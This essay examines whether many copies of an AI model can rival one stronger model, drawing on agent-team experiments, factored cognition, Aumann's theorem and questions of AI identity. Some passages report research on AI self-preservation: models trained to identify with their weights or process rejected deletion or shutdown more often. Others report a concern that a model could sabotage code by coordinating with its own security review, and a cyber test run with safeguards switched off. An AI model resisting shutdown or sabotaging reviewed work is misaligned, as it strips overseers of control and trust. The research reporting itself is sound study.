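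WybeCoder comes closest to such a test, since its team of agents kept improving long after the point where the sequential agent should start again. The team's most impressive result was a verified version of Heapsort, a sorting method that is difficult to prove correct. Models had failed when asked for the whole program at once. People then divided it into three routines and wrote a specification for each, and the team proved all three using 357 agents. Part of the credit belongs to those people, and Gloeckle and colleagues regard so many agents as a sign of some inefficiency.

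When there is a deadline, speed can determine whether a problem gets solved at all. At 50 tokens a second, one agent can write about 4.3 million tokens in a day, and a larger budget doesn't raise that limit. If a company has a day to find a flaw in its software before attackers do, a thousand agents with a λ of 0.5 could do in that day what would take one agent a month.

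## Can many copies match one more capable model?

A developer can run a few copies of a stronger model or many copies of a weaker one for the same money. The weaker model may be the better buy if it can solve the problem with enough attempts or a good division of the work, but extra copies won't help if the problem needs an idea the weaker model can't come up with.

### Ten thousand physicists

An article about companies on AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that many minds can't always match one better mind. A company comes closest to what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. It can do far more thinking than any one person, as long as the work splits into "human-sized pieces", such as designing every part of a smartphone. But according to the article, ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity,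 because Einstein's thinking was qualitatively better than theirs.

Einstein's path makes the example less clear-cut. In 1907 he realised that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, and this became the basis of general relativity. He needed eight more years to find the equations. A mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, had to introduce him to the geometry of curved spaces, and around 1912 Einstein considered equations close to the right ones but dropped them for three years. Ten thousand physicists might have done this later work faster. They could also have recognised the finished theory, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859. But in 1907 they would have had no such test for picking his starting idea out of a thousand others.

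If the group has to rely on one member having the right idea, statistics gives a rough sense of how far numbers can go. Suppose that the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. The best of a hundred attempts will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of ten thousand about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. The number of attempts that a weaker model needs to match one average attempt by a stronger model therefore rises very steeply with the gap between them:

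| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | about 27 |
| 3 | about 450 |
| 4 | about 19,000 |
| 5 | about 2 million |

Nobody knows whether the quality of real ideas follows a bell curve this far from the average. On some problems the weaker model's success rate may be zero, and then no number of attempts is enough.

The group also has to recognize a member's good idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake, and it won the game. One member of a committee of strong players might well have suggested the move, but the others would probably have voted it down. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team that chose its moves by internet vote, though the team surely included people who saw better moves than some of those it played.

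### Breaking hard thinking into small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has explored the opposite possibility, that workers with very limited time can do hard thinking together if they divide it finely enough. In an arrangement he calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person answering a question can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Each copy does only a little work, and none has to understand the whole problem. Christiano hoped to build capable AI systems this way out of weaker ones that people could trust.

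*Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk by Ought, a nonprofit research group with Christiano on its board, introduced a project to study this idea, which is now called factored cognition. Early tests used people instead of AI. In one, from late 2018, each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then handed the code to someone who had never seen it. The relay teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

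Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the steps. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

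Without any evidence, the judges guessed right on 20 of 51 claims. With full arguments for 49 of the claims, the judges as a group accepted 11, of which 10 were true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on that choice. Under another reasonable rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The results didn't show whether arguments with subclaims worked better than arguments with quotations alone.

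Most of the false claims that got through did so because the judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could easily mean teenagers. The reviewer meant adults in their twenties, but the clues were scattered across the review, and no short quotation could convey them. True claims often failed for a similar reason. A reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any single sentence.

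Copies of an AI would face much looser limits than these. A copy can read the whole review in seconds, so it wouldn't have to rely on a few quotations. But an expert had already divided each argument into steps, which may be the hardest part. Errors also add up as arguments get longer. If judges accept each valid step 90% of the time, a sound argument with five steps passes only 59% of the time. If they accept each valid step 99.9% of the time, a sound argument with a thousand steps still passes only 37% of the time.

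Formal mathematics avoids most of these problems, because Lean checks every step and each statement contains everything needed to understand it. The teams that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem are probably the most successful example of factored cognition so far. But they were following a proof that Wiles had already spent years finding. Any finished proof can be split into small steps, so their success is little evidence of whether people working in small steps would have found the proof.

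The same distinction appears in the essay *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, which discusses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He produced nearly 3,900 results and often said that the answers simply came to him. Later mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of the results by ordinary reasoning, but the essay identifies nobody since who has worked the way he did. It therefore expresses doubt that explicit verbal steps could reproduce his intuition. A reader replied that a group could study how such a mind works and imitate it, but that this might take vastly more effort than the original thinking.

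Christiano accepts that dividing the work can't beat letting one person think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that even people who each have only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. The difficulty arises when the work requires knowledge that no single worker has time to learn. Suppose each worker starts out knowing arithmetic and has one day, enough to learn algebra, before someone else takes over. It is unclear how the group could invent a method that depends on understanding calculus, unless the workers follow rules whose purpose none of them understands.

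Factored cognition therefore works only if every essential step can be made small enough for one worker. Repeated attempts don't need a divisible problem, but they need someone or something that can recognise a good idea. The argument about the physicists works only if both approaches fail, which means that the theory can't be broken into ordinary steps and that the physicists would either never have had the key idea or not have seen its value. An AI's copies can also combine the approaches by splitting up the parts that divide easily and each attempting the rest at length, so they face fewer restrictions than Christiano's workers.

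### One hundred agents in teams of ten

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of whether many copies can match one more capable model. The researchers gave 12 long tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, a small Chinese model with 27 billion weights. The tasks included writing fast programs for AI chips, finding the source of groundwater pollution from well readings, designing a stiff beam, filling gaps in a Lean proof and completing a browser-security exercise. Agents had six hours for the browser exercise and 12 hours for each of the other tasks.

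Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of ten that shared a message board but had no manager or assigned roles. The prompt suggested that team members post clear successes and failures, with the exact change and the score. In every case, the result was the best score any agent reached.

With 100 agents in total, ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and 27% better on average. With only ten agents in total, one team did 10% better than ten separate agents. The advantage varied enormously between tasks, which use different scales:

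| Task | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in a Lean proof | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying points in a network | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing adverts on a grid | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Fast text-generation program | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Adding more separate agents soon brought smaller gains. The first 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from all 100, and the first 50 achieved 81% to 100%. More attempts at the same level would have added very little. Sharing results let teams reach scores that separate attempts didn't. On one of the chip-programming tasks, the average team scored 13.1, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 11.8.

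#### Why teams of ten did best

On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of grouping the 100 agents, up to a single team of 100. Ten teams of ten did best on three of these tasks. Two teams of 50 did best on the fourth, the network task, where both teams reached the maximum score. Ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than one team of 100.

Their explanation uses the bell curve again. If *μ* is the average result of one agent or team, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *N* is the number of independent tries, then:

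- expected best result = *μ* + *σ* × *a*

Here *a* depends only on *N*. It is 0 for one try, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, a separate agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives:

- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The measured results were 81.5 and 95.1. Going from a hundred tries to ten lowers the expected best score by only about one standard deviation, so grouping the agents into teams of ten helps if working together raises the average by more than that. A single team of 100 gets only one try, so its average would have to be as high as the best result from ten teams of ten to match them on this task. The formula correctly predicted which side would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It did badly where many attempts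 failed or where scores bunched up just below a ceiling.

On all four tasks, the average score fell when a team grew from 64 to 100 agents. One likely reason is that agents copied each other. In a team working on the groundwater task, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best answer within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good result quickly, but it can leave everyone in a large team exploring the same approach. The message board may also have held the largest teams back, because its index could no longer show every post. Each task had only one or two runs at this size, so it is hard to say how general the decline is.

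Teams did worse when a manager replaced the message board. With one agent assigning all the work and collecting the reports, they scored below agents working separately on all three tasks compared. Workers had to wait for the manager and couldn't see each other's results. Cursor succeeded with planners on a different kind of task. A database has hundreds of parts to assign, while the agents here were all trying to improve one short file or a set of numbers.

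#### Against GPT-5.6 Sol

Wang and colleagues then compared the Qwen teams with separate agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, at the same cost. A 12-hour Qwen run cost about $18 in computing time, so a team of ten cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. For the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the Lean task, eight teams of ten Qwen agents reached 52.0 and five Sol agents reached 47.9, a ratio of 16 Qwen agents to each Sol agent. Sol's results varied little between runs on many tasks, so extra runs added little, while the best Qwen result kept improving as more teams were added.

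The result depends on how costs are counted. At list prices per token, the best Qwen arrangement matched or beat Sol on six of the eight tasks. However, the Sol agents all worked alone, and part of Qwen's advantage came from teamwork, which might have helped Sol too.

Results for another model suggest that it might not have helped much. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is stronger than Qwen, teams clearly beat separate agents on two of eight tasks and had a shrinking lead on a third. The two approaches tied on three tasks, and separate agents did slightly better on the other two. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less where a single agent already does well.

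All 12 tasks are scored, so an agent can make a small change, see whether its score goes up and tell its teammates. On ten tasks it could check its score throughout the run, and on the other two it had to rely on its own tests until the final grading. The team also didn't need a judge to pick its best answer. The exception was the text-generation task, where nearly every attempt scored zero for hours, so the agents had little to share, and separate agents did better than the team.

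Many engineering problems, such as making software faster or a wing lighter, come with a score, and the result should carry over to a good number of them. It carries over much less well to the physicists' problem, because in 1907 nobody could have scored a half-finished version of general relativity.

### When the weaker model never succeeds

Small differences between models seem to matter far more in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes how three models, with their safeguards switched off, tried to compromise a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished,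 and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

This looks like a threshold, a level of ability below which a model almost never succeeds and above which it almost always does. Twelve successes in a row make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is above 78%. But ten failures in a row, for example, would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, at which a few dozen attempts would almost certainly include a success. Even a hundred failures wouldn't rule out a rate of 3%. The test therefore shows a large jump in what one run can do, but not that a thousand copies of Sol, or a well-organised team of them, would have failed too.

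The browser exercise in Wang and colleagues' study gives a better idea of what adding agents can do, because it used 100 of them. It awards up to 16 points for reaching a series of milestones. One Qwen agent averaged 3.75 points, the best of 100 separate agents reached 6, and ten teams of ten reached 7. These gains left Qwen well below the stronger DeepSeek model, which reached 16 with both separate agents and teams.

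These two tests also show why Sol can lose to a crowd of weaker agents in one setting and fail as the weaker model in another. A crowd can make up for lower skill when partial progress is visible and each agent can build on it. If success requires several difficult steps in a row, a model that is less reliable at each step may almost never finish. A copy that is 90% reliable at each step completes 20 steps 12% of the time, while one that is 60% reliable does so about once in 27,000 attempts.

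### Trading training for inference

Developers face a more general version of this choice when they decide how much to spend on improving a model and how much on running it. Researchers describe the tradeoff with an exchange rate, the extra inference compute needed to make up for a given cut in training compute.

Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in 2021, using AI systems that play Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The systems searched through possible moves before playing, and longer searches made them stronger. Jones found that a system with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. In 2023 Epoch AI compared several techniques, mostly for language models, and estimated that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could typically make up for a tenfold cut in training.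 The range was wider when answers were easy to check.

The best choice also depends on how often the developer will use the model. Suppose a strong model costs $100 million to train and solves each problem for $10. At Jones's rate, a model that costs $10 million to train would need $150 of inference per problem to do equally well. The weaker model is cheaper overall until the developer has solved about 640,000 problems, so using it with much more inference makes sense for a company with a single hard problem but not for one with a billion users. If both models already exist, as Qwen and Sol did, only the cost of running them matters.

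*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the best-known rules for designing models covered only how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, and ignored the cost of running the model. If the developer expects to spend heavily on inference, the best division changes, and a smaller model trained on more data can be attractive because each copy costs less to run.

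More recent work suggests that how well extra inference compute can substitute for a more capable model depends on the task. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference compute could outperform one 14 times larger at equal total compute, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, using the compute for more training worked better. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Drawing more answers and using a reward model to select one is better than collecting more training data when the reward model is accurate and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

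The exchange rate therefore gets worse on harder problems, which is where people would most like to use many copies. If the weaker model solves a problem 10% of the time, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the same chance takes about 2,300 attempts. If its success rate is zero, more attempts don't help, and the developer has to train a better model or change the problem.

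### Mixed teams

A developer can use different models for different parts of a job. In Cursor's SQLite experiment, using a strong model (Claude Opus 4.8) as the planner and a cheap one (Cursor's own Composer 2.5) for the workers cost about an eighth as much as using GPT-5.5 in every role. Nearly all of the saving came from replacing the GPT-5.5 workers, which had cost $9,373. Planning cost about $930 with Opus 4.8 and $1,190 with GPT-5.5.

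Lin argues that only a few steps in a large task need a top model, such as first dividing up the work and making the main design decisions. Once a strong planner has turned a vague goal into explicit instructions, a weaker model can follow them. If this is right, each argument about numbers is partly true, and a mixed team makes use of both. The planner does the parts that require better thinking, and the workers do the human-sized pieces.

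The results fit this account but don't prove it. After four hours, the new system's databases passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, whichever models it used, and all of them eventually passed every test. But Cursor didn't publish a run with Composer 2.5 as both planner and worker, so we can't tell whether the cheap model could have planned the job just as well for less money. Cursor also sells Composer, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a cheap worker is good enough.

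A better planner can also make the whole run more expensive. Cursor tried Claude Fable 5 as planner, at about twice Opus's price per token. Fable used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less than it did with Opus. But its Composer workers used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost substantially more.

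## In what sense could identical copies have different viewpoints?

A team of different models has some variety because their developers trained them differently. Copies of a single model lack this source of variety, but people still describe them as having different perspectives. "Different perspectives" can mean several things, which are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in humans.

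Suppose a manufacturer has two copies of a model investigate why some of its batteries catch fire. The copies are separate processes, so stopping one leaves the other running. They have different evidence if one reads the laboratory reports while the other reads the supplier's records. Even if they read the same documents, they might have different beliefs or values, so that one is quicker to suspect the design or cares more about the cost of a recall. They could also have the same evidence, beliefs and values but approach the problem differently, with one running simulations and the other looking for similar fires at other companies.

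Two human investigators would probably have read different documents, and they would probably also weigh the same evidence differently and approach a problem differently. Copies of an AI are always separate processes, as two people are, and an operator can easily give them different documents. Getting them to differ in how they weigh the same evidence or approach a problem is harder, because their training is identical and only their contexts and chance can make them differ.

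### Knowing everything except which copy you are

Even perfect duplicates can be unsure which of them they are. Philosophers use the term "self-locating beliefs" for beliefs about who, where or when one is. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. He had believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and fixed the sack only when he realised that he was the shopper and came to believe "I am making a mess".

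Self-locating beliefs can lead people who agree on the facts to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses another of Perry's examples, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both know which of them the bear is attacking, but the one being attacked curls up into a ball while the other runs for help.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They can't find out by learning more facts about the world, because they already know them all.

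In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from a group of philosophers. They have created a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Both remember being Dr. Evil. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be either one, and should therefore seriously consider surrendering.

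Elga's argument for equal probabilities uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they also create a duplicate of him, and both wake up with the same memories and experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

- probability of heads = 10%
- probability of heads, if he is Al = 10%
- probability of heads, if either "heads and I am Al" or "tails and I am the duplicate" is true = 10%

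Let *a* be Al's probability that he is Al. From the first two claims, "heads and I am Al" has a probability of 0.1*a*, and "tails and I am the duplicate" has a probability of 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim then gives:

- 0.1*a* ÷ (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1

This is true only if *a* is one half.

The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga thinks that waking up gives Al no new information about the coin, so Al should still give heads a 10% chance. He doesn't think Al can use his memories of being Al to conclude that the coin landed heads, because the duplicate would have the same memories. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*,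 rejects the principle behind the argument. He thinks such principles usually confuse uncertainty with known risk and can lead to incoherent beliefs.

Two copies of a model with the same context are in much the same position as Al and his duplicate. Telling one of them that it is copy 17 helps with dividing the work, but it doesn't help the copy find out why the batteries catch fire. A copy that learns it is number 9,000 also learns that the operator thought the problem deserved at least 9,000 copies, but this is an ordinary fact that the operator could have told all of them.

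Philosophers disagree about whether purely self-locating information can ever be evidence about anything else. *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* argues that people who accept a particular view of rationality should say that it can't. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, uses the Sleeping Beauty Problem to argue that it can. In this puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the first waking. Titelbaum thinks Beauty should give heads less than a 50% chance when she wakes.

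The puzzle arises because the result of the toss determines how many times Beauty wakes. A similar puzzle would arise for copies if an operator started one copy when a coin landed heads and a thousand when it landed tails. But the cause of the battery fires doesn't determine how many copies the manufacturer starts. So even if Titelbaum is right, a copy that knows which one it is won't be any better at finding the cause.

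### What two copies should conclude from a disagreement

Differences in evidence are much more useful. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and then receive different evidence. It proves that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other and tell each other their probabilities have common knowledge of them.

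The proof starts with all the possibilities that remain open given what is common knowledge. The evidence that person A might have seen divides these possibilities into groups. If it is common knowledge that A gives an event a probability of 80%, the event's probability must be 80% in every group. Its overall probability is a weighted average across the groups, so it must also be 80%. By the same reasoning, person B's probability must equal the overall probability, so A's and B's probabilities can't differ.

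Suppose the only possible causes are a design flaw and contaminated material, and both battery investigators start by giving each a 50% chance. Copy A reads a laboratory report that is four times as likely if the design is flawed as if the material was contaminated, so its probability of a design flaw rises to 80%. Copy B reads supplier records that are three times as likely if the material was contaminated, so its probability of a design flaw falls to 25%.

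When the copies compare their conclusions, each learns something from the other's number. Copy A knows that B also started at 50%, so B must have found evidence that favours contamination by three to one. If the two sources are independent once the cause is known, A can combine the odds:

- odds of a design flaw = 4/1 × 1/3 = 4/3
- probability of a design flaw = 4/7 ≈ 57%

Copy B does the same calculation and also reaches 57%. The disagreement was useful because it showed that each copy had evidence the other lacked, and it disappears once both copies use all the evidence.

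This calculation would give the wrong answer if the copies had read the same document. Suppose both had read the laboratory report and reached 80%. If each treated the other's number as new evidence, they would multiply 4/1 by 4/1 and conclude that the probability was 94%. The correct answer is still 80%, because there is only one report. Agreement between copies is weak evidence unless they drew on different sources.

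A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann gives the example of two people who toss a coin without knowing how biased it is, and who start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Someone who has seen one head in one toss should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If A has seen one head in one toss and B has seen one head in four, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Averaging these gives 1/2, but together they have seen two heads in five tosses, so the correct probability is 3/7, or about 43%.

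Two copies can even agree while missing an answer they could find together. Suppose a machine works exactly when two switches are in the same position. Each copy sees a different switch and knows that the other is equally likely to be up or down. Both copies give the machine a 50% chance of working, and exchanging these numbers doesn't help. If each reports the position of its switch, they both know whether the machine works. Copies therefore need to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

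### Where real copies depart from the theorem

Two copies of one model have more similar priors than any two people do, because the same weights give nearly the same probabilities for the same text. Aumann discussed the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. Copies tend to share their biases, so if both trust laboratory reports too much, they may agree on a probability that is much too high, without either correcting the other.

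A copy's prior is also hard to separate from its evidence. In the theorem, everything a person learns is evidence, but much of a copy's context affects its answers without being evidence about the question. If one copy's instructions call it an experienced design engineer, it may suspect a design flaw more readily, although the instruction gives it no information about the batteries. Even the order of the documents may matter. An operator can therefore make copies with the same weights behave as if they had different priors or different values.

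Randomness can make copies disagree even when their contexts are identical. Suppose a model reads the same documents many times and blames the design in 80% of runs and the material in 20%. Two copies that read these documents will give different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Both have the same evidence, so their disagreement shows only that the model is unsure.

The largest difference between real copies and the people in Aumann's theorem may be that the people in the theorem have already worked out everything that follows from their evidence. They would have nothing to discuss in pure mathematics. For example, two of them who knew the axioms of mathematics and the definitions in the Riemann hypothesis would immediately see any proof of it that exists. Real copies have to search for a proof, and none of them can try everything, so it helps if they take different approaches, even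 when they all start with the same information.

Copies that try different approaches end up with different evidence. If one copy spends a day on an argument that fails, its context contains the reason for the failure, and it can tell the other copies so that they avoid the same mistake. Copies can rarely share everything they learn, though, because their reports have to be short.

### What counts as one AI

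It is natural to ask whether copies with the same weights but different evidence are one AI or several. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, a post about AI safety, argues that this question combines several separate ones. Two copies may share some of the following but not others:

| What the copies share | What they are likely to have in common |
|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge, abilities and biases |
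| Context | Evidence and work so far |
| A searchable store of notes | Anything that either has written down |
| Rewards during training | Reasons to work towards the same result |
| A role in training, such as critic | Habits for that kind of task |

For example, the thousand agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in November shared their weights and a database but had separate contexts, so they were one AI by some of these standards and a thousand by others. Moonshot's lead and worker agents came from the same original training but had different weights.

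Small changes in how copies receive their instructions can affect how separate they are. Suppose a model writes a program, and the operator then asks for a security review at the end of the same context. The model will reuse the intermediate results it computed while writing the program. The post raises the concern that a model trying to sabotage its work could use those results to coordinate the program with the review. If the operator instead puts the new instructions at the start of a separate context, the reviewer has to process the program afresh, without the writer's intermediate results. It still has the same weights and may have the same blind spots.

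*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system. People can think of Pando as one organism or as thousands of trees, depending on what they want to know. Kulveit suggests that an individual AI could similarly be a single conversation, everything running on one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps the same name and general character. It may sometimes be useful to treat all of today's leading AI systems as a loose collective, because their training is similar.

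Identical copies could also have different viewpoints if they play different characters. The helpful assistant that users know as Claude is one character, and Kulveit imagines a sneaky one called Fraud running on the same weights. Developers could probably also train a different model to play a character, given enough examples of how that character behaves. The stated aims of two copies with the same weights could therefore differ more than those of two different models playing the same character.

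Kulveit also describes an experiment in which a person holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence. The person can easily stage a fight but will find it hard to have a real one, because one brain controls both hands. Copies told to argue opposite sides may face a weaker version of this problem, since each can easily predict what the other will argue. Unlike the hands, however, each copy can have information that the other lacks.

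The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to count interlocutors by conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation, rather than to the model or to a process on a particular machine. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which customers can use reliably even though no single machine contains it. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the opposing view of the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the characters exist only in users' minds. Birch argues that there can't be a single continuous mind behind a character, because several models may contribute to one conversation.

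None of these answers changes what a team can work out. If a thousand copies have read a thousand different reports, they have the same information whether we call them one AI or a thousand. But Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that a model's own answer can affect its behaviour. They trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, making five versions of each, which identified with different things: their weights, their current process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text left out any wishes, plans or value judgements, so it contained no instructions to protect anything.

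Hao and Ho then gave the models a series of choices. The versions that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to delete every copy of those weights. Those that identified with their current process were 52 points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to end that process.

The training also changed whether the models considered a copy to be themselves. Hao and Ho told each model that an identical system was running elsewhere, with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that system was itself. The original models answered yes less than 1% of the time. The versions that identified with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, and those that identified with their current process never did.

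In another test, the models had to decide whether to approve their own shutdown and replacement by another system. The versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the replacement was identical, but 18% if it was unrelated. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time in the same two cases. If models behave the same way in real teams, a copy that identifies with its weights will be more willing to stop and let another copy finish its task.

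These were short written choices, so they may not predict what an agent would do during days of work. Hao and Ho also changed the weights, so their versions of a model were no longer strictly copies. The experiment shows that very narrow training can give systems that started out identical different preferences in the same situation, but not whether instructions alone would have the same effect.

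### Several voices in one model

A single copy can also produce something that looks like a discussion. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others of how two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reason. As the models worked, they wrote exchanges between different points of view, questioning, checking and reconciling the claims made from each. The researchers call this a "society of thought".

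According to Evans and colleagues, these exchanges account for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Their evidence comes partly from encouraging the models to reason this way, and partly from observing that good answers often contained arguments. Nobody had trained the models to debate. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to use more conversation of this kind.

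Evans and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a social process even within one mind. Their results also fit a less ambitious explanation, which is that a model raises objections and answers them because this is a good way to catch mistakes, as a person writing an essay alone may do. On either explanation, one copy can approach a problem in several ways, so a developer doesn't necessarily need several copies to get a proposal and a criticism of it.

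The line between one agent and many may become less clear as agents learn to divide themselves. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a hard problem and starts an internal debate. One participant gets stuck on part of the problem and starts its own debate, which ends once that part is solved. The number of agents working on the same job might then go from one to fifty and back to one within a day.

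Separate copies still have an advantage over voices within one context, because they can study different material or work on the same problem without seeing each other's reasoning. Voices within one context all see the same text, and each new voice reads what the earlier ones wrote, including their mistakes. If a task needs neither different material nor independent reasoning, one copy arguing with itself may do just as well and use fewer tokens.

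## How alike do copies think, and what makes them diverge?

A second copy helps most when it avoids the first one's mistakes. How often it does so depends on the error correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Even a low correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging many answers.

### The effective number of copies

Suppose *N* copies each estimate the cost of a bridge, and the operator averages their estimates. Let *v* be the variance of one copy's error, which measures how widely the errors scatter. If the errors are independent, the average has a variance of *v*/*N*, so using a hundred copies reduces it a hundredfold. If every pair of copies has an error correlation of ρ, the errors cancel less well:

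- variance of the average = *v* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) ÷ *N*

The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies whose average would have the same variance:

- effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 copies with ρ at 0.2, this is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. More copies would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also 5. Ten copies are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and twenty to 4.2. Survey researchers have used this formula since the 1960s, because interviews with five members of one household give less information than interviews with five strangers.

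Bay and Yearick found that copies of one model answer any single question almost independently. But their errors over a whole test are correlated, because the copies all tend to fail on the questions that are hard for the model.

The formula is about averages. It doesn't limit a search with a proof checker, where one success in a thousand attempts is enough. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that it doesn't determine the result of a vote either. For example, copies might be right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2. Five independent voters with that accuracy would be right 68% of the time. If a thousand copies all repeat one shared answer a fifth of the time and vote independently otherwise, their majority is right 92% of the time. Copies of one model behave more like a second case, in which they are right 82% of the time on half the questions and 38% of the time on the other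 half. The average and the correlation are practically the same, but a thousand votes get only half the questions right.

### Copies of one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions. These ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty copies were worth 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If each model's errors had been centred on the right answer, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74%.

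The copies answered independently. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between teammates. But the average itself was wrong, and averaging more answers from the same model can't correct that. One cause was that all 15 models skewed their estimates towards about a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This explained only about 17% of the shared error.

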